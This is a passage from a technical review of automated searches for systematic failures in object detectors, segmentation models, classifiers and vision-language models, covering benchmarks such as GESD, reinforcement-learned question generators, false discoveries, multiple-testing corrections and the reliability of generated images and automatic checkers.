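A prompt such as "a plate in the grass" supplies the correct label for testing a classifier, but not the plate's location in the picture. A tester needs that location to check an object detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model gives a class to every pixel, so the tester needs the plate's exact outline. A vision-language model returns free text, so the tester needs the correct answer to each question asked about the plate.

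Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely a predicted box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the IoU is 0.5, a common minimum for counting a detection as correct. An object with no matching box is a false negative, and a predicted box with no matching object is a false positive.

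A model can therefore give many right and wrong answers for one picture. Suppose a detector finds 19 faces in a crowd and misses one behind a hand. If the search marks the whole picture as an error, the 19 easy faces obscure the pattern. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GH-ESD to look for failures in detectors and segmentation models, measured this effect for the slice "faces partially hidden by objects". When they scored each face separately, 80% of the ten best matches belonged to the slice, compared with 60% when they scored whole images.

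The cause of an error can also lie outside the bounding box. In an example from *VISLIX* (2025), a detector wrongly reported an object where there were three barrels. A region twice the size of the box shows that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar, which probably caused the error. A list of tags can also miss how objects relate, since "bicycle" and "occluded" don't specify what is in front of the bicycle.

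In AdaVision, people judged each detection or caption by eye. Automatic searches need annotated images, scenes built with known answers, or another model to judge the outputs.

### Conditions that a model can score by degree

GH-ESD uses annotated images. Zhang and colleagues, who work at Apple, published the first version in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. For a bicycle detector, it works like this:

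1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lists conditions that might cause errors. Some are ready to test, such as "bicycle at night". Others are only topics, such as "bicycle occlusion".
2. A vision-language model captions regions of some of the images with these topics in mind. The language model extracts details from the captions, such as "by a person", removes duplicates and writes new conditions, such as "bicycle obscured by a person".
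3. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, receives the coordinates of each region and the question of whether the region matches the condition.
4. GH-ESD keeps the condition if the detector's errors increase with the strength of the match.

The strength of the match comes from the raw scores $z$ that Qwen gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word. For a condition $h$ and a region $u$, it is

$$c^{(h)}(u)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

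The match is 0.5 if the two raw scores are equal and 0.88 if the score for "yes" is higher by 2. On part of their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also tried having the model output a number directly or choose among "yes", "no" and "not sure". Both methods worked much worse.

For the last step, they take the regions with a match above 0.5 and sort them by match. They then slide a window along this list and fit a straight line in each window, with the match on one axis and the error on the other. They ignore windows with too few regions (fewer than five, for example). The result for the condition is the steepest slope in any window:

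$$\text{Trend}(h)=\max_w\,\text{slope}_w.$$

They keep the condition if this exceeds 0.2. They reason that Qwen's occasional false matches shouldn't produce a steady rise in errors.

Taking the steepest window can easily produce a positive result by chance. Suppose a detector misses 20% of 50 bicycles, the matches are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the misses are unrelated to the match. A line fitted to all 50 would still have a slope above 0.2 about 30% of the time. Choosing the steepest of many smaller windows makes such a slope even more likely. If five bicycles have matches from 0.90 to 0.92 in equal steps and the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 40. The values Zhang and colleagues report for the hidden faces, 1.32 and 0.84, suggest that their windows usually covered a wider range than in this example, but the problem remains for small slices.

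The test can also reject a real failure. If a detector misses 60% of closed umbrellas regardless of how clearly they match the description, the slope of its error rate is zero. But an error rate that rises evenly from 0% to 11% as the match goes from 0.5 to 1 is enough to pass, so a developer should still compare the error rate with a baseline.

False positives need a different comparison. GH-ESD examines objects that the detector found, objects that it missed, and boxes that it got wrong. It leaves out dumpsters that the detector correctly ignored, so nearly every region that truly fits "dumpsters that look like a truck" will be an error, whether the detector mistakes half of all dumpsters for trucks or one in a thousand.

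Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between match and error. It separated real conditions from false ones about as well as the slope test, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77, and the result held after correcting for the number of conditions tested. This version seems better because it offers some protection against chance findings. Neither test is much better than setting a minimum error rate, which had an F1 score only 3.7% lower on average than the slope test.

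### The GESD benchmark

To measure how well such searches work, Zhang and colleagues built GESD from 12,116 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. They ran four detectors and a segmentation model on the images and pooled the errors. Three computer vision researchers then defined 42 error slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Examples include "closed umbrella missed" and "red traffic sign is mistakenly detected as stop sign".

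The main measure, Precision@10, is the share of the best-matching slice's top ten examples that belong to the expert's slice, as in Konforti and colleagues' tests. These are the averages for detection, with results for the top 5 and top 20 as well. The main competitor is *HiBug2*, which searches combinations of tags:

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
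| HiBug2 with GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| HiBug, adapted to single objects | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the work, reported the same 0.73 but compared it with 0.31 for the older HiBug. Adding HiBug2 to the comparison reduced the lead from 0.42 to 0.10. That lead is not very secure, because GH-ESD's scores on the 21 detection slices range from 0.2 to 1.0, so its average alone has a standard error of about 0.05.

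GH-ESD's shorter list of results is a clearer advantage. It produced 102 slices, of which 74% resembled one of the experts' slices, and together they covered 90% of the experts' slices. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% resembled an expert's slice, and together they covered 71%. A developer could read 102 descriptions in an afternoon. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote GH-ESD's descriptions and judged the resemblance, which may have favoured GH-ESD.

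Most of the performance comes from the language model's general knowledge. The conditions from the first step alone gave a Precision@10 of 0.62, almost the same as HiBug2's. The conditions drawn from the image captions scored only 0.21 by themselves but raised the combined result to 0.73.

A serious limitation of the benchmark is that a search gets no credit for finding a real failure that the experts left out. For every object outside the chosen slices, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer so that unknown errors wouldn't interfere with the evaluation. For example, they report that GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. Distant cars are not one of the 21 detection slices, so if this test used the GESD predictions, most of the relevant errors had already been removed.

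Erasing the other errors probably also makes the listed slices easier to find. In ordinary data, a detector would miss people for many reasons, and a search would have to tell these apart. In GESD, the only missed people left are those in cars. The best match for "person in the car missed" was "out of focus person", with a Precision@10 of 0.9. Similarly, "airplanes with custom paint jobs" scored 0.9 for airplanes whose masks were too large because something was in front of them. A developer who believed either description would collect the wrong photographs.

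Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a discovered slice could help repair Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They retrained it with more weight on images in which a person probably hides part of a bicycle. Its mean average precision for bicycles (a standard summary of how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct) rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it only to 28.6, but used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so the detector may have learned less in the same number of passes through the data. A fairer test would use the same learning rate and give extra weight to randomly chosen bicycle images.

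### Street scenes with known positions

A tester who places the objects in a scene already knows the correct bounding boxes. Boreiko and colleagues used this approach to test car detectors with BEV2EGO, which places two cars on an overhead map of a crossroads and chooses their positions, angles, sizes, types and colours at random. The second car is always close to the first, so one often hides part of the other. Camera geometry determines where each car should appear from the street and which side should be visible.

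Boreiko and colleagues use one image model to produce each car from the required angle and another to fill in the surroundings, guided by the outline of the road and a prompt such as "cars are driving in a forest". Without the road outline, the second model sometimes put cars on trees or in the sea. The researchers made 1,200 scenes, with nine versions of each. Zarei and colleagues also know the car's position in advance, because they change only its surroundings.

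Boreiko and colleagues measure failure with the Mean Median Score. For an IoU threshold $i$ and version $j$ of a scene, let $p_{ij}$ be the detector's highest confidence in "car" for any box that overlaps the real car by at least that threshold. With $n$ thresholds, the score is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\operatorname{median}_j\,p_{ij}\bigr).$$

Lower is better, and a detector that is certain about every car would score 0. The table gives the scores at an IoU of 0.5 as percentages, next to each detector's mean average precision on MS-COCO, or COCO for short:

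| Detector | Precision on COCO | Score on all cars | Coupés | Sports cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (improved version) | 46.7 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 36.1 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 | 37.7 | 48.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 | 42.9 | 57.0 |

YOLOv5x6 is the best of these on COCO but much worse than Faster R-CNN on the generated scenes. Boreiko and colleagues take this as evidence that developers should test the weakest groups and not rely on averages. But average precision, the COCO measure, depends only on how confidence scores rank the boxes, so it would stay the same if a detector halved all its scores. The Mean Median Score for a car found with 90% confidence would rise from 10% to 55%. So YOLOv5x6 may just be less confident about the cars it finds. The test also reduced the resolution of some scenes to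 as little as a quarter, which might particularly hurt YOLOv5x6 because its developers trained it on large images.

Comparisons within one detector avoid most of this problem. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of these five detectors, and all five did better on coupés. The effect of colour depended on the type of car. Across ten models, black was the worst colour for sports cars, white for sedans and orange for SUVs. But each of the 55 combinations of type and colour appeared only about 44 times, at random positions and sizes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

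Individual failures show how sensitive detectors can be to occlusion. YOLOv5n gave a partly hidden blue car a 32% chance of being a car, which fell to 0% when the car in front covered slightly more of it. Near a lake, Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat, but recognised it after a change of colour. The lake may have contributed, but it can't be the only cause of such errors, because YOLOv5x6 also mistook a partly hidden sports car on a snowy street for a boat.

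### Segmentation errors without labels

Outlining every object by hand is slow, so developers often have many more unlabelled road images than labelled ones. To find errors in unlabelled images, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, cut out every region that a segmentation model had labelled "person" and ran a detector that can search for any named object on each one. If the detector found no person, they treated the region as an error.

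They then used CLIP to find the three most similar errors and captioned all four. They counted an error as systematic if the images and captions were similar to one another and the caption did not resemble the word "person". They found that two segmentation models trained on American road images repeatedly labelled snow and parts of cars as people, and metal car parts as bicycles.

On the American images, the second model was right about whether a region was an error only 65% to 75% of the time. People who checked the final results agreed with 68% to 95% of them. The method doesn't measure how often the models label snow as a person, so it finds recurring errors without showing that snow has a high error rate. It also looks only at regions labelled "person" or "bicycle", so it can't find a pedestrian that the model missed, which is usually the more dangerous error.

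Singh and colleagues found only random errors on a second set of images, taken in fog, snow, rain and darkness. This is surprising given the results for snow on the first set. The second model may have missed recurring errors, because it was less accurate on these images and did no better than chance for one combination.

### Training a model to ask difficult questions

A vision-language model can fail because of the question as well as the image. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain and colleagues keep the images unchanged and train a model, the questioner, to write questions that the target model answers wrongly. The questioner writes two questions about each of 1,000 COCO photographs, the target model answers them, and a larger verifier model judges both the questions and the answers.

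A question is valid if it is grammatical, consists of a single question, requires looking at the image and has one clear answer. Let $V$ be 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the target model's answer is correct. The reward is

$$R=\lambda_1(\delta_{\text{meaning}}+\delta_{\text{wording}})\,V(1-C)-\lambda_2(1-V).$$

The questioner earns a positive reward only for a valid question that the target model gets wrong, and it loses points for an invalid one. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the size of the reward and the penalty. The two $\delta$ terms encourage variety. The first is small if the question is close in meaning to an earlier one that the target model got wrong on the same photograph. The second is $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of earlier questions that began with the same two words. For the hundredth question beginning "How many", it is 0.01.

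Reinforcement learning then makes the questioner more likely to generate questions with above-average rewards. The target model never changes. In the main experiment, both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

Jain and colleagues tested what happens without some parts of the reward. The last column counts the skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts, that the questions required:

| Reward | Valid questions | Valid questions answered wrongly | Variety of opening words | Skills |
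|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 83.4% | 47.6% | 0.53 | 126 |
| No penalty for invalid questions | 75.8% | 47.5% | 0.56 | 123 |
| No reward for varied wording | 87.2% | 56.5% | 0.19 | 118 |
| No reward for variety at all | 89.7% | 66.7% | 0.16 | 108 |

The reward without variety produced the most wrong answers, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as asking how many objects there were. Ranking the searches by wrong answers would therefore favor the one that was worst at finding new weaknesses. *FuzzingRL* (2026) also trains a questioner with reinforcement learning and reports that the target model's accuracy falls over successive rounds. A similar check for variety would be useful there.

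Before training, 32.2% of the questioner's valid questions received wrong answers. The best method without reinforcement learning raised this rate to 39.9%, while reinforcement learning with the full reward raised it to 47.6%. The rate reached 50.7% when the questioner was trained on existing collections of difficult questions before reinforcement learning.

These figures come from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training. This is a good precaution because the questioner earns the same reward during training when the verifier wrongly marks the target model's answer as incorrect as when the answer really is incorrect. Human annotators agreed with Gemini on 80% of its judgements about validity and 75% of those about wrong answers. Random mistakes by Gemini would tend to make the methods look more alike than they are. The greater danger is that the trained questioner writes questions that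 Gemini also misjudges, which would inflate the questioner's score.

Some of the questions do seem confusing. During training, they changed from short questions about obvious objects to long ones that identify an object by its position or texture. Jain and colleagues praise a question about a traffic light to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. People don't usually describe positions in a photograph by compass directions, so a developer may learn little about ordinary use from a wrong answer. The question also combines several steps, although the validity check is supposed to exclude compositional questions.

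To describe the failures, Jain and colleagues had language models group the questions by the skills they required. They then compared target models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On questions about recognising signs, the models failed 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9% of the time, so the larger models were only slightly better. Results for logos were similar. On questions about small differences, the failure rates were 58.2%, 44.4% and 12.2%, but the 8-billion-parameter model belongs to a newer generation, so its size may not explain the improvement. Signs and logos in everyday photographs are often small, and the judge may also misread some of them.

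The failure rate for a skill depends on which model writes the questions. On questions about user interfaces, the 8-billion-parameter model failed 23.5% of the time when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote them and 50.0% when a 7-billion-parameter model did. So a 50% failure rate for signs doesn't mean that the tested model misreads half of all signs. To show a systematic failure, a tester would have to ask the same plainly worded questions about photographs with and without the suspected condition, such as small or partly hidden lettering, and compare the error rates.

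## Separating real findings from false discoveries

A search that compares error rates with and without a condition will report some false discoveries, which are systematic failures that disappear on fresh, valid images of the described kind. They can come from chance, pictures that don't show the right object, labels that people would dispute, or a description that fits the failures but doesn't identify their cause. All four tend to make the model look worse than it is, because the search keeps the conditions with the most errors, regardless of what caused those errors.

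### Chance

Metzen and colleagues tested minivans under 1,230 conditions with 16 images each. Suppose a classifier errs on exactly 5% of the images under every condition, so that there is nothing to find. The chance that a given condition still shows four or more errors is

$$P(X\ge 4)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{16}{i}\,0.05^{\,i}\,0.95^{\,16-i}\approx 0.0070.$$

That is small for one condition, but there are 1,230 of them:

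| Errors in 16 images | Measured error rate | Conditions expected to show at least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 53 |
| 4 | 25% | 9 |
| 5 | 31% | 1 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.1 |

About nine conditions will seem to have five times the true error rate. Each looks convincing by itself, since the 95% confidence interval for 4 errors in 16 runs from about 7% to 52% and excludes 5%. But that interval is valid only for a condition chosen before seeing the results, and these nine were selected because of their results, which is selection bias. A developer who generated another 16 images for each should expect about 7 errors in the 144 new images, compared with at least 36 in the first 144.

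Even a real failure will tend to have a lower error rate on new images, because conditions at the top of a ranking usually got there partly by luck.

The median loss that Metzen and colleagues use happens to protect strongly against false discoveries, while a search that counts errors lacks this protection. The median is high only if the model gets at least half of the 16 images wrong, and at a 5% error rate the chance of that is about 1 in 3 million.

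The number of tests is often larger than the number of conditions. A tester who checks ten possible wrong labels for each of 1,230 conditions makes 12,300 comparisons on the same images. Prompts that a person or an agent tried and abandoned also count as tests, but usually nobody keeps track of them.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported failures that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for flagging groups on which a model does badly:

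1. Calculate a p-value for each of the $m$ conditions, meaning the chance of a result at least this bad if the condition made no difference.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $\frac{k}{m}\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false reports.
4. Report the first $k$ conditions.

With $\alpha$ at 10%, the nine lucky conditions would need p-values of at most $\frac{9}{1230}\times 0.10$, or 0.00073. A condition with four errors has a p-value of 0.0070, almost ten times that limit, so the procedure does not count it as a finding.

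Now suppose that 30 of the 1,230 conditions really have a 40% error rate. About 25 of these and one of the harmless conditions will show five or more errors. The limit for 26 conditions is 0.0021, and five errors give a p-value of 0.00086, so the procedure reports all 26. A Bonferroni correction, which uses the same limit of $\alpha/m$ for every p-value, would require six errors and find only about 20 of the 30.

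*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) argues that this looser kind of control suits a search for groups on which a model performs poorly, because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying that the model performs well on it. That seems right for a shortlist that someone will retest, but less obviously so for a published claim about a named product.

Benjamini-Hochberg requires all the p-values at once, but an adaptive search produces them one at a time. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares Benjamini-Hochberg with α-investing, which runs tests in sequence, using part of an error budget on each test and regaining some with every discovery. α-investing works best when the most promising conditions come first, as they should if they were chosen using a language model or an earlier result.

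### Retesting on fresh images

The simplest protection is to retest the shortlisted conditions on new images and exclude the original 16 per condition, because the chance errors that put a condition on the shortlist would inflate its measured error rate. Retesting nine conditions with 400 images each takes 3,600 images, less than a fifth of the 19,680 in the original screen, and requires correcting for only nine comparisons. If a condition's true error rate is 5%, the retest would typically find about 20 errors in 400 images, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 8%, and the condition would no longer look like a failure. The baseline error rate needs an equally careful estimate, since an error in it affects every comparison.

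The ViT-B/16's snowplow errors easily pass, since 300 errors in 1,000 images give an interval of about 27% to 33%.

Wiles and colleagues tested the statistical significance of only two findings, the fly and the crayfish, and both were far beyond chance. Their 36 additional pairs of true and wrong labels have less support. Many of the published rates look like five errors out of a small number of images. For example, 41.67% for lighters with a flame is 5 out of 12, and 17.86% for jeeps in the snow is 5 out of 28. The confidence interval for the lighters would then run from 15% to 72%, still well above their baseline of 5.37%. In most of the other pairs, the error rate rose so much that five errors are enough. But in three of the 36, the condition raised the error rate by a factor of less than three, and five errors are too few to reliably distinguish that from no change. Stopping a count as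 soon as it reaches five also inflates the rate a little, because the batch that ends the count always contains an error.

### Images that show the wrong object

More images reduce the role of chance, but they don't help if the generator keeps producing the wrong thing. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) distinguishes whether a generated test image is a valid input for the task from whether it still matches its intended label. An unexpected prediction is a true misclassification only if both conditions hold.

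Wiles and colleagues measured how often their generator met this standard by generating ten images for each of 200 classes. Of the 2,000 images, 3.95% did not show the named object. In 1.45% of all the images, the object came from the wrong WordNet family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. The second figure is the one to compare with their failure rates, because they did not count confusion within a family as a failure.

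The 1.45% is higher than all three of their baseline failure rates. If a share $q$ of the images is off-class, the classifier errs on a share $e$ of the valid images, and a share $d$ of the off-class images count as errors, then

$$\text{measured error rate}=(1-q)\,e+q\,d.$$

When a generated image shows the wrong object, a classifier that correctly rejects the intended label is counted as wrong, so $d$, the measured error rate on such images, is close to 1. If $q=1.45\%$ of the generated images show the wrong object and the true error rate is 1%, the measured error rate is 2.4%.

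If the test and baseline images have the same share of off-class images, a real effect looks smaller in relative terms. With a share of 1.45%, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 4% is measured as a rise from 2.4% to 5.4%, so a fourfold increase looks like slightly more than a doubling. A false discovery can appear when the condition makes the generator fail to produce the object more often. Suppose the classifier errs on 0.5% of valid images with or without the condition, but the condition raises the share of off-class images from 1.45% to 6%. The measured error rate then rises from 1.9% to 6.5%, and the condition seems to more than triple the errors.

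Adding conditions to a prompt can make the image generator leave out the main object. When Wiles and colleagues asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, they got a lemon and no saltshaker. They measured their 1.45% error rate on plain prompts, so it may not apply to longer ones.

The generator's errors don't affect every class equally. Porcupines were the only class that the generator systematically got wrong. For flies, the off-class rate must be well below 1.45%, or the classifier could hardly have had a total failure rate of 0.48%. The ten images of each class can't establish this directly, because even if all ten are right, the true off-class rate could be as high as 31%.

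Checking the images a model fails on is more efficient than checking a random sample. Wiles and colleagues generated about 2,800 images of flies on flowers, and the ResNet-50 failed on 4.11% of them, or roughly 115 images. One person could look at all 115 in a few minutes and remove any that don't show a fly. A random sample of the same size would contain only about five of the failures.

*DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs while keeping their layout. People judged that more than 99.7% of the edited ImageNet pictures kept their labels, so off-class images can account for at most 0.3 percentage points of the error rate. This is a much safer margin, at least for edits no larger than the ones people judged.

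### What a second classifier can show

A second classifier offers a quick check, as when ConvNeXt-B recognised the small orange minivans that VGG16 had often called snowplows.

By the same reasoning, nearly all of the ResNet-50's "bee" errors on the prompt for a fly on a flower were probably on pictures of flies. The generator might sometimes draw a bee instead, since so many photographs of insects on flowers show bees. But the ResNet-50 made the "bee" error on 0.72% of the images, while the better of the two Vision Transformers made it on only 0.0027% of images from the same prompt. If bees drawn by mistake explained the difference, the Vision Transformer would have had to rank "fly" or a close relative among its top three labels for more than 99% of those images, which is hard to believe.

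This evidence is incomplete, though. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it may label a strange, half-melted vehicle a minivan because no other label fits better. Two models trained on ImageNet may also agree because they both rely on the same cue, such as snow. If both models fail, the image may not show the intended class, or it may just be difficult. Discarding every image that the second model gets wrong would therefore remove the weaknesses that the two models share. Such weaknesses are common. Wiles and colleagues found that most failures of one network recur in another of the same design.

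Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that without something like a human judge, there is no reliable way to identify these false positives.

### Filters and vision-language checkers

Automatic filters can discard valid images along with off-class ones. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by testing two filters on generated images that people had labeled. A filter based on CLIP's similarity between the image and the class name caught 90% of the off-class images but also discarded 36% of the valid ones. The paper's own filter adds comparisons between the changed image and the original, using image features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained without text. It discards an image that fails two of its four tests. This filter caught 88% of the off-class images and discarded only 12% of the valid ones.

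Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are off-class. The CLIP filter keeps 613 images, 5 of them off-class, and the combined filter keeps 842, 6 of them off-class. Both reduce the off-class share from 5% to less than 1%, but the CLIP filter loses three times as many valid images. The lost images tend to be hard. Under the tested conditions, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell less on the images kept by the CLIP filter than on the images people had approved, so the filter hid part of a real weakness. With the combined filter, the drop was close to the one on the approved images.

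Recent work gives a fair idea of how reliable vision-language models are as checkers. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) reports high agreement with people on 100 images, and Hu and colleagues also report high agreement for their GenOlympiad prompts. *TRACE-Bench* (2026) and *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tested checkers on a harder task, judging pictures that had to combine several reference images. Hayes and colleagues used prompts written to provoke mistakes.

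| Source | What the model checked | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* | Identity of the object | 98% |
| | Details of the context | 94.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pass or fail on 365 items | 95.3% |
| *TRACE-Bench* | Yes/no checks on 400 images | 85–88% |
| *MDMR-Bench* | 5,924 yes/no checks | 80–85% |
| Hayes and colleagues | Whether the image follows a difficult prompt | 67% |

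Automatic checks are much more reliable for confirming that a picture shows a plate than for judging how several things in it relate. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model disagreed with people on 168 of 1,200 items, and 53% of the disagreements concerned combinations of attributes or relations between objects. Even simple conditions are hard to check when the picture is unclear. *DefaultShift* (2026) reports that an automatic labeller identified the background correctly in 87% of the clear cases, but in only 71% of all cases if unclear ones count as errors. For colour, the figures were 91% and 79%.

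How the tester questions a checker makes a large difference to how often it agrees with people. On 117 questions that depended on particular evidence in the image, Hu and colleagues' checker agreed with people 68.4% of the time when asked directly and 91.5% of the time when it first had to ground its answer in that evidence.

A 95% accurate checker still raises many false alarms when off-class images are rare. If 1.45% of 1,000 images are off-class and the checker is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will flag about 14 off-class images and 49 valid ones. Deleting all 63 would remove more valid images than off-class ones, so it makes more sense to have a person review them.

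Checkers are particularly weak on unusual pictures, which failure searches produce on purpose. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that five models correctly counted the legs of animals with an extra leg only 2.12% of the time, apparently because they answered from memory. *CounterCount* (2026) objects that one extra leg is a small visual change, so some of these errors may have occurred because the models failed to detect it, not because they relied on memory. Either way, a checker may approve a picture that a person would reject at once. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its checker was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text, which might themselves confuse a classifier.

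Old checkers make the opposite mistake of marking correct images as wrong. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 images marked as wrong by the original checker for GenEval, a widely used test of image generators. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them as correct.

Adding a second vision-language model is weaker protection against false discoveries than it seems. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and models compared pairs of images for how strongly they expressed a value. The models agreed with one another 74% of the time and the people 54%, but the models' majority answer matched the people's little better than chance. The people answered "about the same" for 30 of the 60 pairs, and the models for 5. Judging values is far more subjective than spotting a fly, but the result shows that several checkers can share the same mistaken standard.

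### Disputed labels

Even when a generated image is accurate, it can be debatable whether the model made an error. When a ResNet-50 labels a crayfish in a net "chainlink fence", it misses the crayfish but responds to the net. ImageNet has no class for fishing nets, so a model that attends to the net can only give it the label of something else. The other common mistakes for these images were "honeycomb", "window screen" and "spider web".

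Whether this counts as a failure depends on the rule. These are three possible predictions for the same picture, judged by the strict rule that ImageNet tests normally use, by Wiles and colleagues' rule, and by the one that Gao and colleagues used for AdaVision:

| Top three labels | Top label must be "crayfish" | Top three must include "crayfish" or a close relative | Top label must name something in the picture |
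|---|---|---|---|
| spiny lobster, crayfish, chainlink fence | Error | Correct | Error |
| chainlink fence, crayfish, window screen | Error | Correct | Error, unless a net counts |
| chainlink fence, window screen, spider web | Error | Error | Error, unless a net counts |

Counting a label when it is among the model's top three, rather than only when it ranks first, can change the count considerably. Wiles and colleagues also made 30 pictures of crayfish in nets with another generator, DALL·E 2. "Chainlink fence" was the top label for 4 of them but was among the top three for 10.

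The main finding still holds, however. On images from the usual generator, the model made the "chainlink fence" error on 1.73% of images with the net under the lenient rule, and on 2.09% when only the top label counted. Without the net, the rate was close to zero under both rules. So the net does make the model more likely to miss the crayfish, which is a failure for a system meant to identify animals. But "labels the net instead of the crayfish" describes this failure better than "mistakes crayfish for fences", and it suggests a different repair, such as training the model to give several labels.

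Some of their other findings are more doubtful. The model classified images of an airliner with "seats in the foreground" as a minibus 3.05% of the time, but a picture of rows of seats may not show that the vehicle is an aircraft. Similarly, a white apron can look very much like a lab coat.

A model can be marked wrong for correctly naming something else in the image. This is most likely when the tested condition adds a second object, because the baseline images don't contain that object. Conditions such as fog or darkness add nothing else to name, although they can make the right label uncertain. To check for false failures, researchers can show people the image with the predicted label and ask whether the label is true, without telling them which condition is being tested. It also helps to report results under both a strict and a lenient rule for counting a label as correct. A lenient rule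 alone can hide important errors, for instance if it accepts the name of a harmless snake for a venomous one because it treats the two as closely related.

Bad annotations can also produce false discoveries in searches of real photographs, by making a correct prediction look like an error. One expert who used *VISLIX* to examine a car detector's errors said, "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not."

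### Descriptions that fit without explaining

Even when the images are valid and the labels are correct, a person who sees what a group of errors has in common may or may not be right about the model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people are right.

They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in MS-COCO photographs and chose five classes: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each class, they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random samples of misclassified images. PlaneSpot is similar to Domino but groups images by the target model's own features and confidence rather than by CLIP's vectors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 groups, without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, the students looked at 20 images, described in words where they thought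 the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted the description.

Johnson and colleagues then tested the 180 descriptions on a wider set of photographs. They used CLIP to rank the photographs by similarity to each description and confirmed up to 40 matches by eye. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matches was at least 20 percentage points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the class. They dropped 44 descriptions because they couldn't find 15 matches for each. Of the other 136, 70 (51%) were correct.

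| Images shown | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |

Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors. It had done much worse when a language model named its groups, and many of those descriptions were unusable, so its groups may be more useful than their names. Still, about a quarter of the beliefs that people formed from Domino's groups were wrong.

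The number of images that matched a person's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct ($r_s=0.06$). Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions from Domino and PlaneSpot.

A group of errors can be easy to describe even though the model may not fail unusually often on that kind of image. For example, if a model misses the broccoli in 40 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, a method that looks for errors can gather 20 of those 40 into one group. Everyone will see the pizza, and the description will fit every photograph in the group. But the model recognises broccoli on 80% of the pizzas, which may be better than its average.

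The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and they all gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. When descriptions differ, at most one can be the best account of the group, so one person's description is weak evidence even if that person is confident.

The study is small, and the exact percentages depend on how Johnson and colleagues chose the comparison images. The model detected broccoli in 58% of all the broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked as most typical. If the model detected broccoli in 60% of the photographs matching a description, that description would count as correct by their standard, even though the model does no worse on those photographs than on broccoli in general. They used typical photographs as the baseline because searching for a description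 with CLIP also tends to return clear views. When they used the whole class instead, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but their main conclusions held.

Measured accuracy also depended on how matching images were found. For five trial descriptions, the model's accuracy on confirmed matches was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with a search that ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the plain class name. Accuracy differed even though every image fitted its description, because a description like "broccoli with other food" covers both easy and hard images, and the two searches returned different ones.

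Some of the 136 verdicts must also be wrong by chance, since a few are based on samples as small as 15 images. The standard errors are calculated as if the descriptions were independent, but each student wrote 12 and each group appears three times, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Later evaluations have mostly been less demanding. In the user study for *HiBug2*, four participants chose between it and its predecessor on criteria such as how consistent the slices were and how much insight they gave. "Insight" included whether a slice matched the participants' expectations of where the model would fail. These criteria measure whether people like the results, and they favor a tool that confirms what people already believe.

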